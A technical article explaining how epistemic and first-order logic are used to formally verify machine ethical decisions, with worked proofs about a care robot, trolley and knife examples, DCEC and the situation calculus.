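# Formal verification of machine ethical decisions with epistemic and first-order logic

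## What is verified, and the logic needed to follow it

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that act in morally acceptable ways. It draws on computer science and moral philosophy. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, surveyed 48 ethical machines that researchers had built or had described in enough detail to build. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, complain that most work in machine ethics has only an informal evaluation or none, and that very few researchers back their claims with a formal proof.

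Some researchers do attempt the proof. They write down in a formal logic what an artificial agent believes about its situation, add a moral principle as a further formula, and derive a verdict on an action the agent might take. This is a case of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system, or a model of it, has a stated property. In symbols, the thing to prove usually looks like this:

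Γ ⊢ ¬Permitted(r, a)

The Greek letter Γ (gamma) stands for the background theory, the set of formulas that the proof may use as premises. The sign ⊢ means "one can prove", and ¬ means "not". The whole line means that one can prove from these premises that agent r is not permitted to do a. The proof shows that the verdict follows from the premises, but whether the premises are any good is a separate and large question.

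The premises describe the agent's beliefs because a machine has nothing else to act on. Suppose a patient is allergic to a drug, but nobody recorded the allergy. A robot that gives the drug does harm, but most people would judge it differently from a robot that had the allergy on file and gave the drug anyway. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) formalizes this distinction by storing the agent's beliefs separately from the actual state of the environment. The agent decides based on its own beliefs and the consequences it expects, and the environment's state determines whether it can carry out the plan.

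### Early proposals

The philosopher James Moor called this kind of machine an "explicit ethical agent". Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, defines it as one that can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do in them. Moor contrasts it with machines such as cash dispensers, whose designers built in a few safeguards for fixed situations. Tolmeijer and colleagues fairly object that Moor never defines a moral agent. They take "explicit" to mean that the normative premises can be found directly in the machine's program or reasoning. This definition is the one that matters for verification, because without such premises there is nothing to put into Γ.

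Moor also thought it useful to describe these robots as having beliefs, including beliefs in ethical principles, and held that one can do so purely to predict what they will do. The formal work requires no stronger notion of belief. A robot "believes" a formula if the formula is in its stored information or follows from it.

Van den Hoven and Lokhorst (2002), in *Deontic Logic and Computer-Supported Computer Ethics*, proposed a model called DEAL that drew on deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission), epistemic logic (the logic of knowledge and belief) and the logic of action, and indicated how information systems might implement it. Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello then proposed using the idea to control robots in *Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic*, a paper at the machine ethics symposium of AAAI (2005), a scientific society for AI. *Toward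 a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) gave a fuller version of the proposal, in which a robot should perform an action only if there is a proof, in a deontic logic that humans have chosen, that the action is permissible.

In an example from Bringsjord and colleagues, two robots work a night shift in intensive care. One looks after a patient on life support, and could switch off the life support to free organs for five other people. The other looks after a patient in severe pain, and could delay an expensive painkiller to save the hospital money. The group wrote four candidate ethical codes and checked whether they could prove from each one that the best outcome results, with life support on and the painkiller delivered. The proof succeeded for only one code. A second code forbade delaying the painkiller but had no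 rule about life support, so the proof failed even though nothing in that code is objectionable. The hospital proofs contain no belief operator; the group had implemented an epistemic logic separately the year before.

Bringsjord and colleagues favor proof over testing because a robot can pass any number of trials and still fail the next, whereas a proof rules failure out. Moor preferred something close to testing, in which people compare the robot's decisions with human judgments, ask it for its justifications, and build up evidence of its competence one area at a time. But a proof rules out failure only if its premises are right, and someone has to gather evidence for those, so the two views are closer than they seem.

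*Formal Raising* (2026) reviews some of the continuing work in this line. It covers a method by Dennis and colleagues for proving that an agent picks the most ethical plan available under a specified policy. It also covers a logic of obligation over time that Priya and Rao tried out on loan-prediction software and on COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending.

### The two logics

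First-order logic is the logic of objects, their properties and their relations. Its vocabulary has names for particular things (p for a patient, r for a robot) and predicates, which express properties and relations: Allergic(p, penicillin) means that p is allergic to penicillin. It also has function symbols, which build names out of other names. For instance, give(penicillin, p) names the action of giving penicillin to p. The connectives are the familiar "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). Then there are two quantifiers, ∀x for "for all x" and ∃x for "there is at least one x". With these one can state a rule once and apply it to every patient on the ward. The move from "for all x" to a particular case is called instantiation, and the move from "if φ then ψ" together with φ to ψ is called modus ponens. (Greek letters such as φ and ψ stand for any formula.)

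Epistemic logic adds operators that go in front of a formula. Bφ means the agent believes φ, and Kφ means the agent knows φ. When there are several agents, a subscript shows whose belief or knowledge it is.

The standard account of these operators uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) traces the idea to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. At each world, the agent considers possible the worlds that fit its information. Bφ is true at a world exactly when φ is true in every world the agent considers possible there. Suppose a robot's patient chart records a penicillin allergy but leaves the blood group blank. The patient is allergic in every world the robot considers possible, so the robot believes the patient is allergic. The blood group is A in some of those worlds and O in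 others, so the robot believes neither that it is A nor that it isn't. If φ stands for "the blood group is A", then ¬Bφ is true but B¬φ is false, and confusing the two formulas can easily lead to a wrong verdict.

Logicians then impose axioms, each of which amounts to a condition on which worlds the agent considers possible.

| Axiom | Formula | Condition on the worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Closure under deduction | B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ) | None: it always holds |
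| Consistency | Bφ → ¬B¬φ | The agent considers at least one world possible |
| Truth (for knowledge only) | Kφ → φ | The actual world is among those the agent considers possible |
| Positive introspection | Bφ → BBφ | If v is possible from w, and u from v, then u is possible from w |
| Negative introspection | ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ | If u and v are both possible from w, then u is possible from v |

Introspection means that the agent has correct beliefs about what it does and does not believe. Under a rule of inference called necessitation, the agent also believes every logical truth. The usual logic of belief, KD45, has everything in the table except the truth axiom. The usual logic of knowledge, S5, adds the truth axiom and writes K in place of B throughout. Closure and necessitation together give the agent unlimited powers of deduction. This idealisation is known as logical omniscience, and no actual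 machine satisfies it.

### A proof about a care robot

Suppose robot r is about to give penicillin to patient p, and B stands for what r believes.

| Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B Allergic(p, penicillin) | Premise, from the patient's chart |
| 2 | B ∀x∀d (Allergic(x, d) → Harms(give(d, x), x)) | Premise, from medical knowledge |
| 3 | B (Allergic(p, penicillin) → Harms(give(penicillin, p), p)) | Instantiation of line 2 inside the belief |
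| 4 | B Harms(give(penicillin, p), p) | Closure, from lines 1 and 3 |
| 5 | ∀a∀x (B Harms(a, x) → ¬Permitted(r, a)) | Premise, the moral principle |
| 6 | ¬Permitted(r, give(penicillin, p)) | Instantiation of line 5, then modus ponens with line 4 |

The robot believes that p is allergic to penicillin and that giving anyone a drug they are allergic to harms them. It therefore believes that giving p penicillin would harm p. The principle forbids any action that the robot believes would harm someone, so the robot may not give p the penicillin.

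Lines 2 and 5 contain quantifiers, which the steps to lines 3 and 6 remove. For one patient and one drug, the particular case could be written directly, without quantifiers. But a hospital would then need a separate formula for every pair of patient and drug, and more whenever somebody was admitted. The quantifiers are inside the belief in line 2 but outside it in line 5, and this difference in scope matters a good deal.

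The belief operator appears in every line up to the fifth. Without it, the six lines would still form a correct proof, but they would prove that giving penicillin is forbidden because it in fact harms the patient. That version would also forbid the drug to the robot with the incomplete chart, on the basis of a fact the robot does not have. With the operator, the verdict depends on the chart, so line 6 still follows even if the chart is wrong and p has no allergy.

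The table omits part of the reasoning behind line 3. A "for all" statement logically implies each of its instances, so by necessitation the robot believes this implication, and by closure it believes the instance. The proof uses no other axiom about belief, so it doesn't need consistency, truth or introspection. But consistency matters if the robot's information contains a contradiction, such as a chart with an allergy both recorded and denied. Everything follows from a contradiction, so by closure the robot would believe that every action harms someone, and line 5 would forbid it to do anything.

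The proof does not show what the robot should do instead. The robot might offer a different antibiotic, call a doctor or wait, but the six lines do not establish that any of these is preferable or even permitted. Line 5 is a one-way conditional from believed harm to prohibition, and the absence of a prohibition is not a proof of permission. Under the rule of Bringsjord and colleagues, a robot acts only when it can prove the action permissible. Lines 1, 2 and 5 can never prove any action permissible, so a robot that combined them with this rule would do nothing. A usable theory also needs principles that grant permission, and probably some that impose obligations. Bringsjord and colleagues require the robot to take only permissible actions and to perform all the relevant obligatory ones, ties and conflicts aside.

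### Properties of formulas and proof systems

Five technical terms recur in this literature, and some of them have looser everyday meanings.

A model is a set of worlds, together with the facts and the agent's possibilities at each world. A formula is valid if it is true at every world of every model. Logicians often consider only models that meet some of the conditions above. For example, Kφ → φ is valid only among models where every world is among the agent's possibilities at that world. An argument is valid if its conclusion is true at every world where all its premises are true.

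A proof system is sound if everything one can prove in it is valid, and complete if one can prove everything that is valid. In a sound system, a proof of the verdict from the premises guarantees that the verdict is true whenever the premises are. In a complete system, if no such proof exists, then there is a counter-model, a situation in which all the premises hold and the verdict is false. For the care robot, lines 1, 2 and 5 don't settle whether giving p paracetamol is permitted, because it is easy to describe one situation in which they hold and it is permitted, and another in which they hold and it is not.

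A set of formulas is consistent if one cannot deduce both a formula and its negation from it. Inconsistent beliefs make the robot believe everything, while an inconsistent Γ makes everything provable, so one could "verify" both that an action is permitted and that it isn't.

A logic is decidable if some program, given any formula, always stops and correctly reports whether the formula is valid. The standard logics of knowledge and belief without quantifiers are decidable because any formula consistent with their axioms is true at some world in a model with finitely many worlds. *The Relationship between Knowledge, Belief and Certainty* (2013) sets out this theorem. A program can therefore alternate between looking for a proof and looking for a finite counter-model, and it will eventually find one or the other. First-order logic is undecidable, as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936.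 A systematic search will eventually find a proof of any valid formula, but it may run forever if the formula is not valid.

A robot often cannot tell whether no proof exists or it has just not found one yet, and the two cases call for different responses. Bringsjord and colleagues have the robot suspend its behaviour and consult human overseers when the automated methods produce no verdict. That default is sensible for a drug round but less so for an emergency.

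### Verification and validation

Verification, in the sense above, does not check whether the stated property and the model are the right ones. That check is called validation. Line 5 of the care-robot proof, for example, forbids any action that the robot believes will harm someone. If minor pain counts as harm, a robot that knows injections hurt is forbidden to vaccinate anyone. This follows without any logical error. The mistake is in the principle, and finding it takes a person who checks the principle against cases such as vaccination.

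It helps if domain experts can read the formulas. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes robots whose decision-making component is programmed in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. A model checker, a program that tests a property in every reachable state, can check the same code that the robot will run. For example, it can check that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. The paper proposes translating such properties into ordinary language so that stakeholders with no training in logic can compare them with what they wanted. They might well notice that this example does not guarantee that the agent actually reaches the location.

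Dyoub and Lisi carried out both kinds of check on one small model, in which a care robot brings medicine to a competent adult patient who refuses it. The model calculates the risk of physical harm from the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition. At low risk the robot accepts the refusal, at medium risk it tries again later, and at high risk it tries again immediately. The rules are fuzzy, meaning that statements such as "the severity is high" are true to a degree between 0 and 1, and there is no belief operator. "Verification" also has a narrower meaning here, a search for structural faults in the rules. Dyoub and Lisi split their six rules into twelve simpler ones, converted these into a graph and traced which statements could follow from which others. They found no missing rules, loops or redundancy.

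Dyoub and Lisi then compared the model with a reference model built with domain experts, and it failed the comparison. The reference model had a third input, the long-term consequences of not taking the medicine. If a patient is at low immediate risk but would suffer later from a missed dose, the robot tries again later under the experts' rules but accepts the refusal under the original ones. No structural check could have caught this, because the original rules fit together without the missing input. Dyoub and Lisi added it and ran two numerical tests, both of which required a degree above the experts' threshold of 0.7. The revised model passed the first, giving "high risk" a degree of 0.72, but failed the second, giving "try again later" only 0.64, so it still contained an error. Passing both tests would have shown only that the model agreed with these experts, and Dyoub and Lisi leave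 the question of how to construct a good reference model to future work.

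## Combining belief operators with quantifiers

The care-robot proof combines quantifiers with a belief operator in a system called quantified modal logic, whose rules are less obvious than those for either part alone. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) explains why ethical principles need both quantifiers and modal operators. Many principles depend on what an agent believed or intended when it acted, so the logic needs operators that specify a time. Many also compare actions. Proving that a robot chose the least harmful option requires quantifiers, because the proof must show that every other option is at least as harmful.

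Epistemic logic without quantifiers cannot state such a comparison in general. First-order logic can, but treating "a knows φ" as an ordinary relation between an agent and a fact leads to a contradiction.

### The owner of the knife

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) gives a short example. An agent a knows that the owner of a certain knife is the killer. Moe owns the knife, but a does not know that Moe is the killer. If K is an ordinary predicate, the proof runs as follows, where ⊥ denotes a contradiction.

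| Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | K(a, Killer(owner(knife))) | Premise |
| 2 | ¬K(a, Killer(Moe)) | Premise |
| 3 | Moe = owner(knife) | Premise |
| 4 | K(a, Killer(Moe)) | Moe replaces owner(knife) in line 1, by line 3 |
| 5 | ⊥ | Lines 2 and 4 |

The premises describe an ordinary situation in which a detective has not yet found out whose knife it is. The problem is line 4. In first-order logic, if two terms stand for the same thing, either can replace the other anywhere. This is safe in "the owner of the knife is tall", but what a knows depends on how a identifies the person, so the logic must block the substitution inside K. If a also knew that Moe owned the knife, a could deduce that Moe was the killer, and line 4 would be correct.

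A contradiction like this in Γ would make a moral proof worthless, but the substitution causes problems even without a contradiction. Suppose a hospital robot knows that the patient in bed 4 has an allergy, but not that this patient is Mr Silva. With the substitution, one could prove that the robot knew about Mr Silva's allergy, and blame it for ignoring something it could not have worked out.

The RAIR Lab, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's research group, points out the same weakness in the event calculus, a first-order formalism for actions and change. If a fluent belief(a, f) were added to represent a's belief in f, the ordinary rules would again allow substitution inside it.

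Banning the substitution everywhere would go too far. Fitting (1998), in *On Quantified Modal Logic*, discusses a much older case, in which the morning star is the evening star but the ancients did not know it. "They knew that the morning star was the evening star" has two readings. On one, they knew that the two descriptions fit the same object, which was false for a long time. On the other, they knew of that object that it was identical to itself, which was true all along. Fitting's notation marks whether a term gets its reference inside or outside the operator:

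- K⟨λx.Killer(x)⟩(owner(knife)) means that a knows that the owner, whoever that is, is the killer.
- ⟨λx.K Killer(x)⟩(owner(knife)) means that a knows, of the person who in fact owns the knife, that this person is the killer.

One may replace owner(knife) with Moe in the second formula but not in the first.

### Someone on the track

Quantifiers can also appear inside or outside a belief operator. Suppose a robot r controls a railway switch and is about to send an empty trolley down a side track. Its sensor has detected one person there, who is either Ann or Bob. The robot therefore considers two worlds possible, one with Ann on the track and one with Bob.

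B ∃x OnTrack(x) means that the robot believes someone is on the track. It is true, because there is someone on the track in both worlds. ∃x B OnTrack(x) means that there is someone whom the robot believes to be on the track. It is false, because neither Ann nor Bob is there in both worlds. Two moral principles that differ only in this respect give different verdicts:

| Principle | Condition | Verdict on sending the trolley |
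|---|---|---|
| B ∃x OnTrack(x) → ¬Permitted(r, send) | True | Forbidden |
| ∃x B OnTrack(x) → ¬Permitted(r, send) | False | Not forbidden |

The second principle is plainly a bad one, but line 5 of the care-robot proof has the same form. It was ∀a∀x (B Harms(a, x) → ¬Permitted(r, a)), which forbids an action only if the robot believes of some particular person that the action would harm them. Suppose the robot knows that one of two patients is allergic to penicillin, does not know which, and is about to give it to both. Line 5 does not forbid this. The repair is to move the quantifier over people inside the belief:

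∀a (B ∃x Harms(a, x) → ¬Permitted(r, a))

A robot that believes an action would harm p also believes that the action would harm someone, so the repaired principle still covers the original case, but it may now cover too much. For example, a robot planning a million vaccinations may well believe that someone will have a bad reaction without believing this about any particular person. Whether that belief is a reason to stop is a moral question, and a designer can decide it by accident when choosing where to put the quantifier.

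Sometimes the quantifier belongs outside the belief operator. Joshi and Padmanabha (2025), in *A Decidable Bundled Fragment of First-Order Modal Logic Without Finite Model Property*, mention that this form can be read as knowing how or knowing why, since there is a particular x that the agent knows to be the answer. For example, before a robot treats an infection, it should believe that a particular drug works, not just that some drug does.

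### Who exists, and what names refer to

In a possible-worlds account, the designer has to decide which individuals exist at each world, known as the world's domain. The simplest choice is to give every world the same domain. However, the textbook *Logic 2* notes that in a logic of knowledge, this means nobody can be unsure which individuals exist. This assumption is implausible for a robot with imperfect sensors.

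Fixed domains make the Barcan formula valid. The formula takes its name from the logician Ruth Barcan Marcus:

∀x Bφ → B ∀xφ

Suppose three people are in a tunnel, and the robot believes of each of them that they are clear of the track. By the Barcan formula, it also believes that everyone is clear. But a cautious robot might suspect that there is a fourth person, and the formula rules out this suspicion. To allow the suspicion, the designer needs worlds that contain people who do not actually exist.

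The converse formula, B ∀xφ → ∀x Bφ, fails in the opposite situation. Suppose a visitor is in the tunnel, and the robot does not know he exists but believes that everyone is clear of the track. The formula then implies that the robot believes of the visitor that he is clear. If a moral principle lets the trolley move only when the robot has such a belief about each person, the robot can satisfy that requirement for the visitor without having detected him.

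*Logic 2* proves that the Barcan formula is valid exactly when every individual in any world the agent considers possible also exists in the starting world. It also proves that the converse is valid exactly when every individual in the starting world also exists in all the worlds the agent considers possible. If domains can vary freely, neither formula is valid.

Varying domains complicate instantiation, because one can move from "for all x" to p only if p exists. *Logic 2* adopts a version of the semantics in which a simple statement about something that does not exist is false. Line 1 of the care-robot proof, B Allergic(p, penicillin), therefore guarantees that p exists in every world the robot considers possible, and line 3 still follows. Line 6 instantiates the moral principle outside the belief, so it needs a further premise that p really exists. If faulty sensors have led the robot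 to believe in a patient who isn't there, the proof cannot go past line 5.

Fitting shows that varying and fixed domains can each simulate the other. In a logic with varying domains, a designer can get the effect of the converse Barcan formula by adding the single formula ∀x B E(x), where E(x) means that x exists, and the effect of the Barcan formula by adding the single formula ¬B¬E(x) → E(x). With either kind of domain, someone still has to decide and write down which people the robot might overlook or imagine.

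A term is rigid if it refers to the same individual in every world. "Moe" is naturally rigid, while "the owner of the knife" is not. Schwering's *Reasoning in the Situation Calculus with Limited Belief* includes both kinds. In its example, Sally, Frank and Fred are standard names, which are rigid, while fatherOf(Sally) can refer to different men in different worlds. Sally knows that her father is Frank or Fred but learns which only after a paternity test rules out Fred.

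The care-robot proof relied on the unstated assumption that p is rigid. If p abbreviates "the patient in bed 4" and the robot does not know who that is, line 4 can be true even if there is no particular person whom the robot believes the drug would harm. The original line 5 then does not apply. The repaired principle avoids this problem for the patient, but the action still needs a rigid name, and give(penicillin, p) is not rigid unless p is.

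Quantifiers can range over roles, such as "whoever is on the track", as well as over individuals. *Logic 2* shows that B ∃xφ then implies ∃x Bφ, so the distinction between the two trolley principles disappears. The resulting logic also has no complete proof system. The designer can avoid both problems by suitably restricting which roles count.

### Belief through rules of inference

The deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC), which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use, represents knowledge and belief as operators. It writes B(a, t, φ) for "agent a believes φ at time t", where φ may itself contain operators. The language is sorted, meaning every term has a type, such as agent, moment, event, action or fluent. Its first-order core is the event calculus, with formulas such as happens(e, t) for "event e happens at time t" and Holds(f, t) for "fluent f holds at time t". Other operators express perception,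 common knowledge, communication, desire, intention and obligation.

DCEC explicitly rejects possible-worlds semantics. Its semantics is proof-theoretic, so the meaning of an operator lies in the rules for proving things with it. The main rule for belief is this, for any set of formulas Δ:

If B(a, t₁, Δ), Δ ⊢ φ and t₁ ≤ t₂, then B(a, t₂, φ)

If a believes everything in Δ, and φ can be proved from Δ, then a believes φ from then on. Knowledge has a matching rule, and φ also follows from K(a, t, φ). An agent knows what it perceives and believes what it knows. If one agent tells another that φ, the hearer comes to believe only that the speaker believes φ, which is sensibly cautious. Another rule turns obligations into intentions. If an agent believes φ, ought to do something if φ, and believes that it ought to, then it intends to do it. This assumption is unrealistic except for a robot designed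 to satisfy it.

The rules handle the knife example correctly. They do not allow a substitution inside K merely because Moe owns the knife. If the premises include K(a, t, Moe = owner(knife)), however, the rule for knowledge yields K(a, t, Killer(Moe)).

A designer can extend DCEC with any operator by supplying rules for it. But there are no worlds against which to check the rules, so people have to judge them by their consequences. An awkward consequence of the belief rule above is that the agent never gives up a belief, since t₂ can be any later time. Suppose the robot reads at nine o'clock that a patient has an allergy and at ten that the nine o'clock entry was a mistake. Under this rule, it then believes both entries, which contradict each other, and so it believes every statement.

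### Worlds as objects in first-order logic

The other design treats worlds as objects instead of using operators. Every predicate and function that can vary between worlds takes an extra argument for the world. A predicate R(w, v) means that at w the agent considers v possible. Bφ then becomes "for every v, if R(w, v), then φ holds at v". If there are several agents, each has its own R. The table shows some formulas in both designs, with w as the actual world.

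| Meaning | In DCEC | With worlds as objects |
|---|---|---|
| r believes that someone is on the track | B(r, t, ∃x Holds(onTrack(x), t)) | ∀v (R(w, v) → ∃x OnTrack(x, v)) |
| There is someone r believes to be on the track | ∃x B(r, t, Holds(onTrack(x), t)) | ∃x ∀v (R(w, v) → OnTrack(x, v)) |
| a knows that the knife's owner is the killer | K(a, t, Killer(owner(knife))) | ∀v (Rₐ(w, v) → Killer(owner(knife, v), v)) |
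| Moe owns the knife | Moe = owner(knife) | Moe = owner(knife, w) |

The contradiction about the knife does not arise here because owner(knife, w) and owner(knife, v) are different terms. The last row gives the owner at w, and the row above it concerns the owner at each v. This encoding passes the test that the simple predicate fails, although the RAIR Lab reports that first-order encodings of belief all seem to fail.

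The axioms about belief also become ordinary first-order premises. For example, the truth axiom for knowledge becomes ∀w Rₐ(w, w). Some versions of the situation calculus use this design, with situations as the worlds and sensing actions that rule out some of them. The resulting formulas are harder to read. Schwering prefers a version with operators because its proofs are often much simpler, especially proofs about knowledge.

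Each design can express things that are hard to express in the other. With worlds as objects, ∀v (Rₛ(w, v) → Rᵣ(w, v)) means that every world supervisor s considers possible is one that robot r also considers possible, so the supervisor believes everything the robot believes. Stating this directly in DCEC would require quantifying over formulas, which the 2017 version does not support.

DCEC handles intention better than a possible-worlds account does. If a logic defines intention through possible worlds, as it does belief, an agent intends everything that follows from what it intends. A robot that intends to divert a trolley would then also intend the resulting death if that death occurs in all its intended worlds. This would erase the difference between intended and merely foreseen harm, on which the doctrine of double effect depends. DCEC can avoid this problem because its deduction rules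 apply to knowledge and belief, and it need not add one for intention.

The designs also differ in how they establish that an agent does *not* believe a statement. In designs that treat worlds as objects, one proves that the agent considers possible a world where the statement is false. The proof needs premises about which worlds exist, which Schwering's logic supplies with an operator for "φ is all that the agent knows". Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test for double effect instead requires that no proof of a bad intention exists, which nobody can always confirm.

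### Undecidability and ways around it

First-order logic is undecidable, but its fragment with only one-place predicates, such as "x is a patient", is decidable. Saul Kripke proved in 1962 that adding modal operators makes this fragment undecidable. *Are Bundles Good Deals for FOML?* (2022) explains that this happens because a formula can encode a two-place relation when quantifiers outside an operator bind two variables inside it. For example, "the agent considers it possible that x is P and y is Q" can be true of any chosen set of pairs, because each pair can have its own world. Encoding such relations makes the fragment as hard to decide as full first-order logic.

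The best-known remedy is to use only monodic formulas, which have at most one free variable under any operator. The original line 5 is not monodic, because both a and x are free in B Harms(a, x). The repaired principle is, because only a is free in B ∃x Harms(a, x). This makes it easier to compute with than the original, in addition to being a better moral principle.

The restriction does not guarantee decidability on its own, since any formula without operators satisfies it. One has to combine it with a decidable part of first-order logic, such as the guarded fragment, in which each quantifier comes with a simple formula containing all the free variables in its scope. Artale, Hampson and colleagues (2025) prove in *Decidability in First-Order Modal Logic with Non-Rigid Constants and Definite Descriptions* that the monodic guarded fragment is decidable for S5 and for the basic logic whose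 only axiom is closure under deduction. Their result covers non-rigid names and descriptions such as "the owner of the knife", which earlier results excluded. The worst-case running time is doubly exponential.

The repaired care-robot theory fits into this fragment with one change. The fragment has no function symbols, so give(d, x) must be replaced by a three-place predicate Gives(a, d, x), meaning "a is an act of giving d to x". The only axiom of belief the proof uses is closure, so the basic logic suffices.

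However, Artale and colleagues show that the basic logic with fixed domains becomes undecidable again if the premises must hold at every world rather than only at the actual one. Adding a common-knowledge operator, which DCEC has, also makes these fragments undecidable when a name can refer to different things in different worlds.

A newer approach requires each quantifier to stand right next to an operator. Joshi and Padmanabha proved that such a logic can allow both ∃xB and B∃x, the two patterns from the trolley example, and remain decidable. Their proof assumes that domains can grow but not shrink from a world to those the agent considers possible. Their language also has no names, functions or identity sign, so it cannot express that Moe owns the knife. *Bundled fragments of first-order modal logic* (2018) reports that a fragment of this kind is undecidable over S5 models, so decidability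 may not extend to the usual logic of knowledge.

DCEC trades decidability for expressive power. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord expect efficiency problems but are "cautiously optimistic", because people who verify software routinely face similar problems and manage them.

### Agents that believe too much

Both designs make the agent logically omniscient, meaning that it believes everything that follows from its beliefs. In DCEC, this results from the main rule for belief. When worlds are treated as objects, it results from the definition of belief, because anything that follows from facts true in all the agent's worlds is also true in all of them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that normal humans do not reason like this, and suggest that organisations and strategic actors come closer.

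Omniscience means that a verification proof is about an ideal reasoner with the robot's information. Suppose a dangerous drug interaction follows from forty separate records. The proof shows that the robot "believes" the drug is harmful and is forbidden to give it. The actual robot might give the drug before its software has combined the records.

Schwering responds by dividing belief into levels. At level 0, the agent believes what it has explicitly stored, plus what follows by very simple steps, such as inferring "B" from "A or B" and "not A". Each further level allows one more case split, in which the agent considers every possible value of some term and checks that the conclusion holds for each one.

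Suppose the railway robot has stored that Ann or Bob is on the track, that the trolley will kill someone if Ann is there, and that it will kill someone if Bob is there. At level 0, the robot does not believe the trolley will kill someone, because none of the simple steps applies. At level 1, it first supposes that Ann is there and then that Bob is. Someone dies in both cases, so it believes the trolley will kill someone. A principle that forbids any killing the robot believes will happen therefore stops the trolley at level 1 but not at level 0.

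Schwering proves that whatever an agent knows at some level, it also knows in the full logic. For premises of a suitable form, a program can always decide whether the agent knows something at a given level. Without quantifiers, the agent knows everything at a high enough level that it knows in the full logic, but the computation required grows exponentially with the level. Schwering's working hypothesis is that one or two case splits are often enough in practice. LIMBO, the program that implements the logic, still needs to run faster for practical applications.

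The choice of moral principle matters more with limited belief, because a limited reasoner misses some conclusions. If a principle forbids an action when the robot believes it harmful, a missed conclusion can leave a harmful action permitted. If the principle instead permits an action only when the robot believes it harmless, a missed conclusion makes the robot refuse a safe action.

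## Inferring beliefs about actions and their outcomes

The care-robot proof had a premise that giving patients a drug they are allergic to harms them. A premise like this is enough for one action with one known effect. But a plan has several steps, and the effect of each can depend on what the earlier ones changed, so nobody could write a separate premise for every plan. Designers instead describe what each action does and use a theorem prover to combine the descriptions into statements such as "the agent believes that doing action a will cause outcome e".

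The situation calculus is a standard language for such descriptions. A situation is a history, meaning a starting point plus the actions performed since. S₀ is the actual starting point, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing a in s. Every fluent has a situation as its last argument. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2018), in *Specifying Plausibility Levels for Iterated Belief Change in the Situation Calculus*, list the usual parts of a theory: axioms about the initial situations, precondition axioms for actions, a successor state axiom for each fluent, axioms about sensors, and general axioms, for example that actions with different names are different actions.

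### What an action changes and what it leaves alone

In *Epistemic reasoning for machine ethics with situation calculus*, Pagnucco, Rajaratnam and colleagues (2021) describe a self-driving car that cannot stop in time for a pedestrian in front of it. The car can go straight, which will kill the pedestrian, or swerve left into a side fork, where two pedestrians are crossing without the car knowing. It can also sense what is on the left before it chooses.

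A simple formalisation has three actions: straight, left and senseLeft. AtFork(s) means that the car can still choose its road, Ahead(x, s) that person x is in front of it, OnLeft(x, s) that x is in the side fork, and Killed(x, s) that the car has killed x. A precondition axiom gives the circumstances in which an action is possible:

Poss(left, s) ↔ AtFork(s)

The sign ↔ means "if and only if". The other two actions have the same precondition, so the car cannot turn left and then take a different action.

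A successor state axiom gives the exact conditions under which a fluent is true after an action. Either the action made it true, or it was true already and the action did not make it false. Two of the axioms for the car are:

Killed(x, do(a, s)) ↔ (a = straight ∧ Ahead(x, s)) ∨ (a = left ∧ OnLeft(x, s)) ∨ Killed(x, s)

AtFork(do(a, s)) ↔ AtFork(s) ∧ a ≠ straight ∧ a ≠ left

If we substitute senseLeft for a in the axiom for Killed, only the last part remains, because senseLeft is neither straight nor left. The people dead after sensing are therefore exactly those who were dead before, and this follows without a separate axiom that looking left kills no one.

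Each action leaves most fluents unchanged, and without successor state axioms, somebody would have to write down each of these facts separately. Brachman and Levesque (2005) estimate that there are roughly 2 × A × F such facts for A actions and F fluents, or 10,000 for 100 actions and 50 fluents. The need to state all these facts is known as the frame problem. Raymond Reiter's solution, successor state axioms, replaces the 10,000 facts with 50 axioms, one for each fluent.

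A drawback of this solution for moral proofs is that, because of the ↔, the theory rules out any cause of death that the designer forgot. The axiom above lets one prove that turning into an empty fork kills nobody, even if a sharp turn can roll the car over and kill its passenger. The proof would be correct, and only validation could reveal the mistake in the axiom.

### The knowledge fluent

Scherl and Levesque (2003), in *Knowledge, action, and the frame problem*, added the agent's knowledge to this theory by treating situations as possible worlds. Their fluent K(s′, s) means that in situation s the agent considers s′ possible. (The order is the reverse of R(w, v) in the previous section, and this K is a relation between situations, not the knowledge operator.) The agent believes whatever holds in every situation it considers possible. "In s, the agent believes that doing a will bring about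 e" therefore becomes:

∀s′ (K(s′, s) → e(do(a, s′)))

To prove it, one takes an arbitrary situation that the agent considers possible, applies the successor state axiom for e, and checks that e is true.

K is itself a fluent, since actions can change what the agent knows, so it has a successor state axiom too:

K(s″, do(a, s)) ↔ ∃s′ (K(s′, s) ∧ s″ = do(a, s′) ∧ (SF(a, s′) ↔ SF(a, s)))

SF(a, s) is true if the sensor used in action a gives a positive reading in s. For the car, SF(senseLeft, s) is true exactly when someone is on the left. After doing a, the agent considers a situation possible if it results from doing a in a previously possible situation where the sensor would have given the same reading as it actually gave. An action that senses nothing has the same SF value in every situation, so it rules out none of them and only replaces each with the situation that results from the action.

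### The car before and after sensing

At the start the car considers two situations possible: S₀, the actual one, and S₁, in which the fork is empty.

| Situation | Left fork | Deaths if the car goes straight | Deaths if it turns left |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₀ (actual) | Two pedestrians | 1 | 2 |
| S₁ | Empty | 1 | 0 |

Then it senses left. The reading is positive in S₀ and would have been negative in S₁, so do(senseLeft, S₁) drops out and do(senseLeft, S₀) is the only situation left. This changes which beliefs about the options one can prove:

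| Statement | Before sensing | After sensing |
|---|---|---|
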